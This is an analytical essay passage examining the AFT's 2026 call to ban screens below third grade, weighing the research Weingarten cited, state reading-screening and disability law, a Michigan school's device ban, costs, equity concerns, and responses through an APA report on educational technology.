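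The partnership has not yet given her much leverage over the products. She said in the speech that the three companies had agreed in principle to the academy's safety and privacy standard, but that "it's not done until it's done." Sarah Sparks reports that they have been slower to sign on fully because they would have to change their products. If point seven took effect now, it could bar the union's own partners from schools.

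### Phones and teenage anxiety

Weingarten cited Haidt for the claim that phones and social media make children "sedentary, solitary, anxious and depressed." That claim is about older children. She said that more than half of 11-year-olds and 95 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds have a smartphone. Few kindergartners have a phone, and a school tablet running a reading program has no social media feed, messages from friends or contact with strangers.

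Haidt's point about play is more relevant to the early grades. He told the book club that children need to invent games, settle their own arguments and risk a scraped knee, and that "play is the way we wire up our brains." If tablets take time from play in kindergarten, his argument would count against them. But worksheets also take time from play, so a school that replaced 20 minutes of tablet practice with 20 minutes of paper practice would gain nothing by his standard.

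The union's account says that scores on the national test kept dropping after schools reopened, and that Haidt connects this to growing reliance on smartphones. Reading scores did keep dropping between 2022 and 2024, but mathematics scores rose slightly in fourth grade and did not change significantly in eighth. Horvath blames school devices for the same decline, and Weingarten cited the two explanations one directly after the other as if they supported the same conclusion. Both could be partly right, but if phones caused most of the decline, classroom laptops could account for less of it.

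### Do children have shorter attention spans?

Weingarten said that 88 percent of teachers in a survey of 3,000 reported that their students' attention spans were getting shorter. She did not name the survey, which comes from Cambridge International, a provider of school curricula and exams around the world. Tes' *Teachers across the world see student attention decreasing* (2025) gives the number of teachers as 3,021.

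Cambridge International's *Preparing learners to thrive in a changing world* gives the question teachers were asked: "Thinking about students' attention span today, how do you think this is changing?" They could answer that it was getting shorter, wasn't changing or was getting longer, or that they weren't sure or didn't know. The question did not mention screens or specify an age group or comparison period. A physics teacher of 17-year-olds in Pakistan and a primary teacher in Portugal could both have answered "shorter" for different reasons.

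Cambridge International then asked those who had answered "shorter" how this affected learning, and 72 percent of them said students found it harder to stay focused on complex topics. That is about 63 percent of all the teachers (0.88 × 0.72). But more than 90 percent of the teachers also said technology helps them plan and deliver lessons. When asked about the challenges of technology, 71 percent selected screen time, but only 11 percent considered it the greatest challenge. The most common choice for greatest challenge was over-reliance on technology, at 34 percent.

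A study described by The Hechinger Report (2026) would have supported her argument better. In it, 75 percent of US teachers from kindergarten through second grade said attention spans had dropped since the pandemic. The study is very probably *Instructional Strategies to Maintain Students' Attention* (Godwin, Moreno and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed a nationally representative sample of 796 teachers in those grades. Unlike the Cambridge survey, it covers the right country and nearly the right ages. But it still records teachers' impressions, and the pandemic brought school closures and missed preschool along with tablets, so it can't show what caused the drop.

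Tests of attention show much less change than teachers report. Daniel Willingham, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, reviewed them in the union's magazine, *American Educator*, a few months before the speech. His *Ask the Cognitive Scientist* column describes an analysis of 179 research reports that used the same paper-and-pencil test between 1990 and 2021. People taking the test look through rows of similar figures and cross out every letter *d* with two dashes. Children's average performance did not change over that period, and adults improved slightly.

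Scores on two tests of working memory did fall, by 0.06 and 0.17 standard deviations over several decades. Willingham compares the larger drop to a half-inch difference in average height between two rooms of 100 men each, which an observer would be unlikely to notice.

He also reviews studies that follow the same children over time, which tend to find that more screen time predicts slightly weaker control of attention later, even when researchers account for how well the children could concentrate at the start. Other factors may also explain this link, since parents may give a restless child more screen time, or families with heavy screen use may differ in other ways. Some studies of young children found no effect on attention when parents chose educational programs and watched with the child.

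Willingham nevertheless believes the teachers. He suggests that students can still pay attention but more readily choose not to, and gives two possible reasons. One is that phones and apps have made them less willing to wait for rewards. Researchers measure this willingness by offering people a choice between, for example, $10 tomorrow and $20 in eight days. People who use technology more tend to be somewhat less willing to wait, with an effect size of about 0.25.

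He also suggests that schoolwork seems duller because students unconsciously compare it with what is on their phones. In one experiment, people sat for 15 minutes with only their thoughts to entertain them. Those in a bare room were less bored than those in a room with a laptop, a Lego puzzle, a jigsaw and crayons, none of which they were allowed to touch. If this carries over to small children, a classmate's tablet game could make a worksheet seem more boring, but so could Lego, which nobody proposes to remove from kindergarten.

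Weingarten reported the main idea fairly, saying that students are "likely" less willing to pay attention, not unable. She then stated as fact that they are so used to quick rewards online that schoolwork bores them. Willingham is more careful, writing that too little research exists to show that either explanation plays a substantial role. Both explanations also concern entertainment on phones and apps, so they support phone bans better than a ban on school tablets. If children's capacity to pay attention is largely intact, the claim that devices have "rewired" their brains is also harder to defend.

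### Library books and phone bans

Weingarten praised the results of phone bans, which she said 31 states had introduced for the school day. (Sarah Sparks counts 38 states, including those with looser restrictions.) Weingarten said library checkouts in Dallas had risen by 24 percent one year into a ban. "Imagine if kids started reading whole books again," she added.

She gave no source for the 24 percent rise in checkouts. It is plausible that bored teenagers without phones pick up more books. But comparing one year with the year before can't rule out other causes, such as new books or a reading campaign, and a borrowed book may go unread. The figure would be more convincing if checkouts had risen less in similar districts without a new ban. It would also help to know whether the increase came from high schools, where most pupils have phones, or from elementary schools, where fewer do.

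Dallas banned phones, not school devices. The result provides very little evidence about children in the early grades, most of whom had no phone.

### The health warning and the pediatricians

Weingarten noted that even Trump officials, "like the acting surgeon general," were warning about children's screen time. The surgeon general's office had issued an advisory on May 20, a week before the speech. The Star's *A vacant surgeon general’s office issues a warning about screen time* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story, reports that the advisory links excessive time online to poor sleep, anxiety, depression and alcohol use. The country had no confirmed surgeon general, as the headline indicates. Space Coast Daily's *Health and Human Services Robert F. Kennedy, Jr., Dr. Stephanie Haridopolos Issue* calls Haridopolos the interim surgeon general.

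The warning is more cautious than its publicity. The U.S. Surgeon General's *Surgeon General’s Warning on the Harms of Screen Use* (2026) says that it did not involve a formal systematic review, that most of the evidence is observational and that findings are mixed. It argues for acting anyway, on the principle that "action cannot wait until all evidence is available." Much of the evidence on school results concerns recreational screen time, or students who do other things on a device during class. The warning also calls for long-term studies of technology use in classrooms, which suggests that good ones do not yet exist.

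For families, they suggest no screens before 18 months, less than an hour a day before age six, and two hours a day from six to 18. A kindergartner who spent 17 minutes a day on a school Chromebook, the rate in Cambridge, Massachusetts, would use less than a third of the daily hour. For schools, they recommend physical textbooks and pen-and-paper work "for all grade levels," with devices in a computer lab and exceptions for pupils who need them because of a disability. This supports the direction of Weingarten's plan, but it applies equally to older students and stops short of a ban in any grade.

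The American Academy of Pediatrics (2026) had moved the other way four months earlier. Its January policy statement put more emphasis on how companies design digital media and how families use them. Coffey (2026) reports in *New AAP ‘Screen Time’ Recommendations Focus Less on Screens* that one of the biggest changes from the 2016 guidance was to set no time limit. Instead, the academy asks parents to consider the individual child, the content, whether the child uses media to calm down, what else the media crowds out, and how the family talks about it. By these criteria, 15 minutes of a good phonics program with an aide nearby is very different from 15 minutes of YouTube, but a "no screens" rule treats them the same.

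The pediatricians have not really addressed classroom devices. Libby Milkovich, who co-wrote the statement, told Coffey that she hopes the next report will examine screen time in schools, now that most give every pupil a device. Weingarten could cite a government warning in support, but neither body had recommended what she asked for.

### The evidence, item by item

Weingarten reused the speech, with changes, in two magazines. The version in AFT's *Where We Stand*, from summer 2026, is much shorter. It keeps the references to Haidt and Horvath but omits the attention survey, Willingham, the foreign examples and the "huge experiment." It also omits her statement that the Education Scorecard "identifies the same correlation" as Horvath.

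*Tapping the Brakes on Devices* (Weingarten, 2026), an article in the fall issue of *Democracy Journal*, also omits that sentence. Saving space is a less likely reason there, because the article keeps the rest of the passage on Horvath. It also changes the share of children who attend public schools from "90 percent" to "over 80 percent" and calls the attention survey "a 2025 international survey," which suggests that somebody checked the facts. The omitted claim was only partly right, but neither magazine explains the omission.

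The speech also includes the unsourced claim that the relationship between student and teacher has "one of the largest effects in educational research." Even if this is true, it counts against tablets only where they reduce children's time with the teacher. But some teachers say they use tablets to free themselves to work with a small group.

The table lists what Weingarten cited on screens, phones and attention. None of the items is a study of how school devices affect learning in prekindergarten through second grade.

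| Item cited | Ages studied or covered | Design | About school devices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haidt on phones and social media | Mainly adolescents | Author's review of trends and studies | No |
| Phone ownership and time online | 11, and 13–17 | Surveys | No |
| Horvath on state test scores | Grades 4 and 8 | Trends before and after an "inflection year" | Yes, but dated largely by online testing |
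| Education Scorecard | Grades 3–8 | Score trends and district comparisons | No |
| Survey on attention spans | Not specified | Teachers' opinions | No |
| Willingham on attention | Infants to adults | Research review, mostly of correlations | No |
| Reading on paper or screen | Mostly university students | Experiments | Similar devices, rarely in ordinary lessons |
| Notes by hand or on a laptop | About 12 and up | Experiments | Laptops, mostly at university level |
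| Student–teacher relationship | Not specified | No study named | No |
| State phone bans | Not specified | Educators' impressions | No |
| Dallas library checkouts | Not specified | One year compared with the last | No |
| Los Angeles | Preschool to grade 12 | New policy, no results | Yes |
| Sweden | Preschool and school | Policy change | Yes |
| Estonia | 2½ to 4 | Survey of parents | No, home use |
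| Italy | Preschool to high school | Policy change | Mainly phones |
| Surgeon general's office | Birth to 18 | Non-systematic review, mostly observational studies | Only in its advice to schools |

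## What a no-screen rule changes in an early-grade classroom

A school that adopted the AFT's first point for 2026–27 would have to replace several things at once, because young children use devices for very different purposes. Alice Rhee told Heubeck that the kindergarten supply list in Fairbanks asked for headphones along with markers and crayons. Some uses would be easy to give up. The Hechinger Report describes a California second grader who used a Chromebook throughout the day, until his teacher wrote home that he was playing Minecraft and watching YouTube instead of working.

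The table assumes that the rule covers only the devices children use themselves.

| Current use | Under the AFT's rule | Likely replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and mathematics practice | Ends | Workbooks, games, small groups |
| Digital books | End | Printed books |
| Games and videos in spare moments | End | Board games, drawing, free play |
| Reading screeners that children take on a device | End | Screeners that a teacher gives |
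| English-learner tests on a computer | End | Paper versions |
| Videos and virtual field trips on the classroom display | Probably continue | – |
| Devices for pupils with disabilities | Continue if there is a compelling reason | – |

### The tests that states require

Many states test children before third grade, when federally required tests begin. At least 33 states require early literacy tests that can identify reading difficulties or track progress, according to *From Policy to Practice* (Brunetti, Foster and colleagues, 2026). Most of these states choose one test for every school or publish a list of approved ones. Many of the tests are screeners, which are short checks to identify children at risk of falling behind.

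Since the 2025–26 school year, California has required schools to screen every pupil from kindergarten through second grade for reading difficulties once a year. Indiana began requiring screening in the same grades in 2018. Indiana also gives its state reading test, IREAD, to both second and third graders, so the AFT's cutoff does not separate tested grades from untested ones in that state.

Federal law also requires schools to test the English of children who are still learning the language, every year from kindergarten on. Most states use a test from a consortium called WIDA. Kindergartners take it one-to-one with an adult, using printed materials. Older pupils usually take it on a computer, but they can take it on paper.

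A school must follow state testing law even if its district bans screens. It could switch to a test that doesn't put children in front of a screen, or argue that the legal requirement is a "compelling reason" to test online. The second option would leave little of the ban on online assessments. Tennessee's lawmakers avoided this problem by explicitly exempting literacy and dyslexia screening from the state's screen limits (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Amid School Techlash, Accessibility Advocates Worry About Exclusion*). Los Angeles and Utah also made exceptions for tests.

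Schools can often switch to a reading screener that children take without a screen. Indiana's preferred screener, Acadience Reading, comes in touchscreen and paper versions. California lets districts choose among four products, which the AFT's plan would affect differently. With Amira, a child reads aloud to software that uses AI to score the reading, so it would conflict with both the plan's screen ban and its ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools. Children also take Stanford University's Rapid Online Assessment of Reading on a device. But in mCLASS, a digital version of a test called DIBELS, a teacher usually sits with one child, listens and enters the answers, so only the teacher needs a screen. DIBELS also comes as free printable materials, and the Nebraska Department of Education (2026) notes that the measures and scoring are the same in both versions.

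Replacing i-Ready would be harder where schools use it for both practice and testing. In Milwaukee, a child who scores below the 25th percentile on the reading screener must take a fuller diagnostic test. *Assessment Hub*, a guide for school staff, says that families can't opt out of the screener and that i-Ready's online test meets the diagnostic requirement. A school that dropped i-Ready would need another diagnostic test. *Why DC Should Not Renew i-Ready*, by Schools Beyond Screens DC, argues for paper tests partly because online ones encourage schools to have children practice on devices.

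### Screening a class of 24 without tablets

The main drawback of a one-to-one test is the adult time it takes. The University of Oregon's *DIBELS 8th Edition Benchmark Administration Timeline* (2026) lists which parts of the test each grade takes at the beginning, middle and end of the year. Kindergartners name letters, split words into sounds, read nonsense words and read real words. First graders also read a passage aloud. Second graders skip naming letters and splitting words into sounds but take Maze, in which they choose missing words in a text.

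Each part lasts one minute, except Maze, which lasts three minutes and can be taken by the whole class together. The table is based on the assumptions that each child needs another three minutes to sit down, hear the directions and change places with the next child, and that Maze takes ten minutes including directions.

| Grade | One-to-one minutes per child | One round for 24 children | Three rounds a year |
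|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 4 + 3 = 7 | 168 minutes (2.8 hours) | 8.4 hours |
| First | 5 + 3 = 8 | 192 minutes (3.2 hours) | 9.6 hours |
| Second | 3 + 3 = 6 | 144 + 10 = 154 minutes (2.6 hours) | 7.7 hours |

A tablet test saves the teacher most of this time. If all 24 kindergartners took a 30-minute test together with headphones, the teacher would spend half an hour supervising instead of nearly three hours testing. But the children would spend a combined 12 hours being tested (24 × 30 minutes), compared with 2.8 hours when the teacher tests them individually. A teacher who listens to each child also hears the mistakes, which may be useful. Brunetti and colleagues say the hardest step in screening is using the results to change lessons.

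The legal minimum may be lower than three rounds. California requires only one a year, which would take a kindergarten teacher under three hours. Indiana requires three from schools where fewer than 75 percent of pupils passed IREAD over three years. These schools must use the state's preferred screener, whose results go into an online system. A school that tested on paper would presumably also need someone to type in the scores.

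While the teacher tests one child, the other 23 need something to do, and in some classrooms they have used tablets. A no-screen rule would increase the need for one-to-one testing and make it harder to manage. An aide could watch the class during testing, or the children could work on paper, though five-year-olds don't always stay quiet.

### Disability law and the "compelling reason"

Some children need a device to take part in lessons. Under the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA), a child who qualifies for special education has an individualized education program (IEP), a plan written by a team of school staff and parents. The Government Accountability Office's *Students with Disabilities* (2025) explains that the team must consider assistive technology whenever it writes or revises the plan, which happens at least once a year. If the team decides that the child needs a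 device to receive an appropriate education, the school must provide it for free. A ban on screens can't override that decision, so the law requires an exception for these children.

Some assistive technology has no screen, such as pencil grips, highlighting tape and picture cards that a child can point to when asking for a snack or the bathroom. One special education teacher told GAO that four of her ten pupils used a pencil grip or a mechanical pencil. Staff in many of the eight districts GAO visited said that teachers often think only of high-tech devices. A no-screen rule might prompt schools to try simpler tools first, but they can't replace every device. One pupil with cerebral palsy, who had lost the ability to type, talked to staff and classmates through a device controlled by eye movements.

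The AFT's exception could still conflict with a child's IEP. Its phrase "to most effectively support" sets a different standard from IDEA's, which is whether the child needs the device. A school that required proof that a tablet worked better than every alternative would be adding a test that isn't in the law.

Vague plans could also cause conflict. Staff in half of GAO's districts said they describe assistive technology in general terms so that they can substitute something else if a device breaks or stays at home. Suppose a first grader's plan says only that text should be read aloud. An app does this when every desk has a tablet, but under a no-screen rule the school might decide that an aide can do it, which works well only when an aide is free. A plan that names the app, or at least says the child must be able to use the support independently, would be safer.

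Children without an IEP have less protection. Some qualify under Section 504, another disability law, which also entitles them to assistive technology if they need it for equal access to school. Others, particularly in kindergarten, have difficulties that nobody has identified yet. Andrew Kahn of Understood, an organization for people with learning differences, told Mollenkamp that screen readers and predictive text can help children with no formal plan. The AFT's exception could cover these children, but a teacher would have to recognize the need and be confident enough to act on it.

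Advocates also worry about stigma. In nearly all the districts GAO studied, every pupil had a tablet or laptop, and a child's assistive technology was sometimes just an app on it. If the class hands in its tablets, that child may be the only one still using a screen. Lindsay Jones, who runs CAST, a nonprofit that promotes accessible teaching, fears that schools will move exempt pupils to another room, or that teachers afraid of breaking a new rule will refuse pupils the devices their plans allow.

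There is little evidence so far that screen limits have kept pupils from using assistive devices. Mollenkamp had found no such case under the new state laws by May 2026, but most of those laws had barely started. The closest example involves a phone ban. Michigan Public's *Screens are leaving schools fast* (2026), an NPR story, describes Soraya Martin, a California ninth grader with dyslexia whose IEP lets her take notes with her phone. When her high school began locking phones in pouches, she had to ask for hers and felt singled out, and some of her teachers didn't know about the arrangement. A kindergartner usually has one main teacher, so such confusion should be rarer, but a five-year-old is less able to point out the mistake.

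Denise Marshall, who heads the Council of Parent Attorneys and Advocates, says barriers to assistive technology have "gotten slightly worse" where districts limit technology, according to AccuTrain's *Carefully Apply Screen Time Limits*. She warns that any blanket policy could violate IDEA. Parents may also find it harder to get help from the federal government, which has cut the office that reviews civil rights complaints.

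Some children with disabilities may do better with fewer devices. Tiffany Munzer, a developmental pediatrician at the University of Michigan, told Heubeck that her patients with ADHD and autism are more likely than other children to wander from a lesson to YouTube, and that a school laptop may not have enough guardrails for them. Making exceptions based on each child's needs is therefore better than giving every pupil with a disability a tablet.

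### Mesick's elementary school

A school in rural Michigan has already tried something close to the AFT's rule. In February 2026, the Mesick district took Chromebooks and iPads away from the roughly 250 kindergarten through fifth-grade pupils at its elementary school. KIRO 7's *This elementary school banned screens in the middle of the year*, a Chalkbeat story, reports that superintendent Jack Ledford asked the principal, Elizabeth Kastl, how much teachers read to their pupils. "That has almost vanished," she replied. Teachers had until the end of the week to put the devices away.

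The school had given every pupil a device since about 2015. In spring 2025, about 18 percent of its third graders were proficient in reading on the state test, half the state average and half the school's figure a decade earlier. A second-grade teacher told Bridge Michigan that technology had supplemented about half of all learning. Other teachers said they had hardly used it, but Kastl thinks some underestimated their use. When she walked through classrooms, she more often than not came back with a list of children on devices.

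The ban is looser than the AFT's rule in that pupils still use screens for tests and where an IEP allows it, and teachers kept their classroom displays. But it continues through fifth grade, three years beyond the AFT's cutoff.

The district set aside $30,000 for books and other materials, and teachers brought back silent reading and games that had been stored in filing cabinets. At indoor recess, children who used to play alone on Chromebooks began playing board games together. One nine-year-old lost access to a digital library book he had been reading, but he told the reporter he didn't really miss his Chromebook and still had his Xbox at home.

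The biggest change was in the 30-minute sessions for struggling readers. Before the ban, a child read a passage aloud from a computer, listened to the software read it back through headphones, read it silently three times and then read it aloud again. Aides moved from child to child. Now the aides sit with the children and work through printed passages. They can see when a child stops following the words with a finger, and they help sound out difficult words. The school didn't need to hire anyone because the aides were already in the room.

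One aide said her pupils, particularly some first graders, were reading more words per minute. Parents and teachers also reported more interest in books. This is encouraging, but children normally read faster as the school year goes on, and these adults knew about the ban and mostly liked it. ClickOnDetroit's *Michigan school district launches no-screens initiative to improve reading* (2026) reports that the district plans to monitor the results.

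The state test from spring 2026 can't show whether the ban worked, because pupils took it only a few months after the change. Statewide, 38.2 percent of third graders were proficient, the lowest share in the test's 12 years, according to Chalkbeat's *As Michigan reading scores fall again, state superintendent is clear* (2026). Later results will also be hard to interpret because Mesick is so small. With 250 pupils in six grades, it has about 42 third graders, so 18 percent is seven or eight children, and each proficient reader adds 2.4 percentage points. Chance alone could easily change the share by 10 points from one class to the next.

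Scores may also rise because the 2025 result was unusually bad. Bridge Michigan reports that "more than 65%" of Mesick's third, fourth and fifth graders combined were not proficient. If the true figure is close to that, the older children did much better than the third graders, and the next third-grade class might also do better without any change in teaching. If the school's changes do raise scores, nobody will know whether the improvement came from removing the Chromebooks, the new books, the extra reading time or the aides' closer attention. A similar school that bought the books and reorganized its reading groups but kept its devices would have been a useful comparison.

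Morgan Polikoff, an education professor at the University of Southern California, criticized the ban as "taking a hammer when you need a scalpel," because it removed good uses along with bad ones. Mesick's reading sessions partly support his point, since the useful change was that an adult read with the children. A school could do that and still use tablets for something else.

### Costs and savings

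Mesick's $30,000 is $120 per pupil. The table applies that figure to a class of 24, with assumed costs of $300 for a laptop that lasts four years and $25 an hour for an aide. The $70 for a practice program is Horvath's estimate for i-Ready.

| Item | Saving | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Laptops, per year | $1,800 | – |
| Practice program, per year | $1,680 | – |
| Books and materials, mainly in the first year | – | $2,880 |
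| An aide during three rounds of kindergarten screening | – | $210 |
| An aide for one extra hour every school day | – | $4,500 |

On these assumptions, the $3,480 saved each year would cover the books and the screening, with $390 left over in the first year, but it would not also pay for an aide for an hour a day. Whether the switch saves money therefore depends mostly on whether children practice on paper by themselves or with an adult, and practicing with an adult seems more likely to help them.

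The savings would also take time. A district gets little back for laptops it already owns, may have to wait for a software contract to expire, and will still need machines for third graders' tests. Workbooks, unlike library books, need replacing every year because children write in them. But repair costs would fall, and districts with old devices could skip the next purchase, which matters because 38 percent of districts expected less money for devices in 2026, according to K-12 Dive.

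Sharing devices is a compromise between banning them and giving every child one. Education Week (2026) reports that Baltimore planned to have pupils in kindergarten through second grade use iPads in groups of at least three in 2026–27. A class of 24 would then need no more than eight. This would not satisfy the AFT, but it would cut the cost of devices by two-thirds and make it harder for a child to spend the afternoon playing a game alone.

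### Children with no computer at home

One argument against a ban is that it hurts poorer children more, because wealthier children will go on using computers at home while others may lose their only chance to learn how. Stewart (2026), in *The equity blind spot in school screen-time policies*, writes that wealthier students tend to use technology to build skills, while students in underserved communities more often experience it as restriction and surveillance. She warns that blanket bans could reinforce this pattern. Ioulia Kovelman, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan who studies how children learn to read, told Bridge Michigan that students who grow up without computers may be at a disadvantage when they start work.

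Ledford, two-thirds of whose pupils are economically disadvantaged, replies that reading is the more urgent problem and that technology skills are easier to teach than social skills. This is fairly convincing for the early grades. A six-year-old who goes a year without using a tablet in class can still learn to use a laptop at eight, when the software will have changed anyway, but a child who can't read by then will struggle in every subject, including any that involves a computer.

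Four in ten American children have their own tablet by age two, according to a Common Sense Media survey cited by Education Week (2026). But that figure doesn't show how many poor families lack a computer, and watching videos on a tablet teaches a child little about using a keyboard. The argument for providing devices at school becomes stronger near the end of second grade, since children who have never used a laptop could be at a disadvantage in their first online state test. A few short practice sessions early in third grade would remove most of that disadvantage.

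A school tablet that stays in the classroom doesn't help a family without a computer at home. Lending those families a device and paying for an internet connection would help them more than keeping tablets in kindergarten, and the AFT's plan wouldn't prevent that.

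## Responses and new restrictions, June to December 2026

Most people who responded to Weingarten's speech in the first weeks argued about AI, older students or classroom technology in general. Few said much about five-year-olds, although her strictest demand was about them.

### Teachers, parents and political opponents

On the day of the speech, Sparks reported the reactions of two teachers, who both responded by talking about AI. Leah Van Dassor, who heads the teachers' union in St. Paul, said she would welcome AI that made her job faster and easier, provided people still made the decisions that need critical thinking. Sari Beth Rosenberg, who teaches history at a New York City high school, warns her students that they will never learn to think critically if they leave the thinking to AI. But she also wants schools to work with the technology companies and "teach kids how to use it." Neither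 view is an argument for removing screens from kindergarten, though both are compatible with doing so.

About a week later, New York's state teachers' union, NYSUT, called for limits on screen time and student-facing AI, according to the Yonkers Times' *NYSUT calls for limits on screen time, student-facing AI in schools*. Like Weingarten, it also called for no companion chatbots before age 16. It promised to work with parents on the role of technology in learning.

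Weingarten had said that parents must have a real say, but her ten points gave them no formal role. Jones and Beam, who write as mothers of young children as well as researchers, find the same gap in the White House's March 2026 framework for AI, which emphasizes child safety but doesn't mention parental consent. They doubt that parents are ready to leave these decisions to institutions. Under the ten points, parents would have no right to withdraw a third grader from i-Ready, or to insist on keeping an app that is helping a first grader learn to read. Parents in Los Angeles got their say by pressing the school board for more than a year, which takes time that many families don't have.

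Some of Weingarten's political opponents agreed with her. Lamb (2026), in *Everyone Agrees*, a column for the conservative seniors' organization AMAC, credits her with a "brief moment of lucidity" while still blaming her for long school closures during the pandemic. He accepts that individual practice on a tablet sounds appealing, since a teacher with an aide can't help 30 pupils in 45 minutes, but he objects that many pupils don't use the devices as intended. His examples are high school students who keep a small YouTube window open beside their assignments and teenagers who spend eight hours a day on screens. Left and right may therefore agree that schools use too much technology without having thought much about kindergarten.

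Lamb also cites an NBC News report that in January 2026 the AFT endorsed a letter from groups representing administrators, librarians and school technology staff. The letter said that pulling back on educational technology would be foolish. The endorsement is harder to reconcile with the speech than the union's AI academy is, because the academy trains adults. The union could answer that older pupils would keep their laptops under its plan, but it went from endorsing the letter to calling for a ban for the youngest in only four months.

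The Trump administration's main disagreement with the union is over AI. Jones and Beam contrast the ten points with the president's executive order on AI education, which seeks to give young people early exposure to AI. Education Week reports that Melania Trump's special guests at a speech included a ten-year-old from Alpha Schools, a private network where pupils spend two hours a day learning reading and mathematics with AI-powered software. However, the same administration's health department published the May warning about screens.

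### The education-technology associations

Axios' *Classrooms lean into analog learning in the AI era* (2026) quotes an argument that CoSN, the association of school technology staff, made in 2025, before the speech. CoSN said technology used "with intention and balance" can support accessibility, enrichment, preparation for work and differentiation, which means giving pupils in one class work at different levels. Preparation for work is a poor reason to give a five-year-old a tablet. Accessibility and differentiation are more relevant, though a teacher can also differentiate with worksheets of varying difficulty.

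Richard Culatta, who runs ISTE+ASCD, a large association for educators that focuses on technology, responded more fully to the wider backlash in June. He told Klein (2026), in *Tech Backlash Prompts Responses From Leader of Top Ed-Tech Group*, that research doesn't support using technology everywhere and all the time. He also thinks that research doesn't support time limits and that such limits harm children. He wants "limits based on quality, not based on the clock."

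Culatta is right that nobody has shown that a limit of 20 minutes a day is better for a second grader than 40. But his claim that time limits do harm is no better supported, because researchers haven't tested what happens when schools take devices away from young children. His example was a high school senior with severe dyslexia who said he would have dropped out without technology. Weingarten's plan would let that student keep his laptop. A first grader with dyslexia could qualify for an exception if someone had noticed the difficulty.

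His argument about timing is more persuasive. Schools handed out devices during the pandemic faster than they trained teachers to use them, and he fears that legislators will now overcorrect just as quickly. Los Angeles can adjust its screen-time limits after a year of data, whereas a state law stays in force, even if public opinion changes, until the legislature passes another bill.

ISTE+ASCD also prepared a guide for schools to use when parents ask whether technology lowers test scores. It draws on about 100 peer-reviewed studies from the past decade. The association has an interest in the answer and chose the studies itself, so a kindergartner's parents might ask how many of the studies included kindergartners and how many found no benefit. On June 29, ISTE and GreatSchools.org, a nonprofit that gives parents information about schools, launched a pledge of "safe and purposeful" technology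 use. *There's a New Pledge for Schools to Show They're Deliberate About Tech* (Klein, 2026) describes it as a way for schools to signal to parents that they are thinking carefully about digital tools. Making such a pledge takes little effort, and parents would learn more from a list of the programs their children use and the evidence for each.

The undated ASCD article *What the screen time debate misses about edtech*, published in the association's magazine, objects that critics treat all screen time as one thing. It discusses a 2019 *JAMA Pediatrics* paper, covering ages 4 to 18, that critics often cite as evidence that screens lower achievement. The paper linked lower achievement mainly to television and video games. The correction is fair and also applies to much of the surgeon general's warning. But some classrooms mix instruction with recreation. The Fairbanks kindergartners, for example,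 moved from i-Ready to other games on the same iPad after recess.

### The July convention

The AFT's delegates met in Washington in July 2026 and reelected Weingarten to a tenth two-year term (Sparks, 2026, *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities*). On July 18 they adopted a resolution, *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, that made her proposal for the early grades official union policy. Under the resolution, the union will "advocate for no screens, including online assessments," below third grade, "except where necessary to support students with disabilities or other compelling educational needs."

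The resolution's exception differs from the one in the speech in ways that could matter to a school. Weingarten had allowed a screen "to most effectively support" a pupil with special needs, whereas the resolution requires that it be "necessary," which is closer to the standard in federal disability law. The resolution also replaces her "compelling reason" with "compelling educational needs," which seems narrower. A state law that requires an online reading test is arguably a compelling reason to put a first grader in front of a screen, but it is hard to describe as the child's educational need.

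The delegates said the rule was needed because children of this age learn best through "human interaction, play, conversation, movement and hands-on experiences." They cited no study and did not mention Horvath or the fall in test scores. Their argument is a better basis for a rule about kindergarten than scores from grades 4 and 8, but it needs evidence that classroom devices reduce play and conversation. The wording is also inconsistent, because the delegates objected to "excessive screen exposure," which is an argument for a limit, but voted for no screens at all.

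The AFT did not act on the criticism about parents. Its resolution commits it to seek a legally enforceable right for unions to negotiate over the purchase and use of AI in the workplace, but includes no comparable right for parents.

In a separate vote, delegates unanimously resolved to advocate for funding to screen children's reading from preschool through third grade. Without online tests, adults would have to give more of the screeners one-to-one, so the union's two positions are compatible only if the funding covers the adults' time.

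The vote commits the AFT to campaign for the rule but doesn't require any school to follow it. It also doesn't commit the larger National Education Association, which has 2.8 million members.

### The psychologists' report

In a report published on September 3, 2026, the American Psychological Association (APA) shared much of the union's distrust of educational software but rejected a ban on screens. A panel of psychologists, learning scientists and educational-technology experts reviewed research on apps, games, tutoring systems and AI tools, and gave advice for people who work with children aged 5 to 18, according to therapytoronto.ca's *With education technology, engagement is not the same as learning*. The report is the most authoritative case against Weingarten's first point. Pedro (2026), in *A new APA report on technology in education*, notes that Dan Willingham helped write it. Weingarten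 had relied on his review of attention research in her speech.

The panel mainly argues that companies and schools mistake engagement for learning. Time on an app, enjoyment and completion rates show that a child is using it. Even a high score inside the app may show only that the child has learned to navigate it. Pedro explains that the panel counts something as learned only if pupils can remember, understand and apply it later, without the tool.

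Suppose a first grader gets 18 of 20 subtraction problems right in an app that displays a number line and gives a hint after each mistake. The next day, on paper and without help, she gets 11 right. The teacher's dashboard shows 90 percent, but 55 percent is the better measure of what she can do on her own. To find out whether the app helped, the school would also need to compare her paper score with the scores of classmates who had practiced with counting blocks and took the same test. If they also got 11 right, the app was no better than the blocks.

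The trials of apps for young children support the same conclusion, since effects were larger on tests the researchers wrote themselves than on standardized tests.

The panel is especially critical of badges, tokens and flashing lights. Chalkbeat's *American Psychological Association calls for higher ed tech standards, not screen bans* (2026) reports its view that features designed to hold children's attention can distract them from learning. The panel also found that software can be good for practicing specific skills, but evidence rarely supports companies' claims about critical thinking. Parshall, however, writes that interactive tools promote learning while tools that merely drill new skills don't. For young children, the trial results fit the panel's view better, because apps had larger effects on letters and counting than on vocabulary or problem solving.

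The panel made ten recommendations. Langreo (2026), in *Students' Tech Engagement Doesn't Equal Learning, Psychologists Warn*, highlights four:

- decide what pupils should learn from a tool, and judge it by that rather than by how much they use or enjoy it;
- ask what other kind of learning the tool replaces;
- choose tools that use learning strategies supported by research; and
- make adults a significant part of how pupils use the tool.

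The panel also wants schools to ask for independent evaluations, not studies the seller commissioned, and to check which pupils benefit instead of relying on an average. In the English onebillion trial, for example, the average result was positive, but the result for children on free school meals was slightly negative and uncertain.

### Standards or a ban

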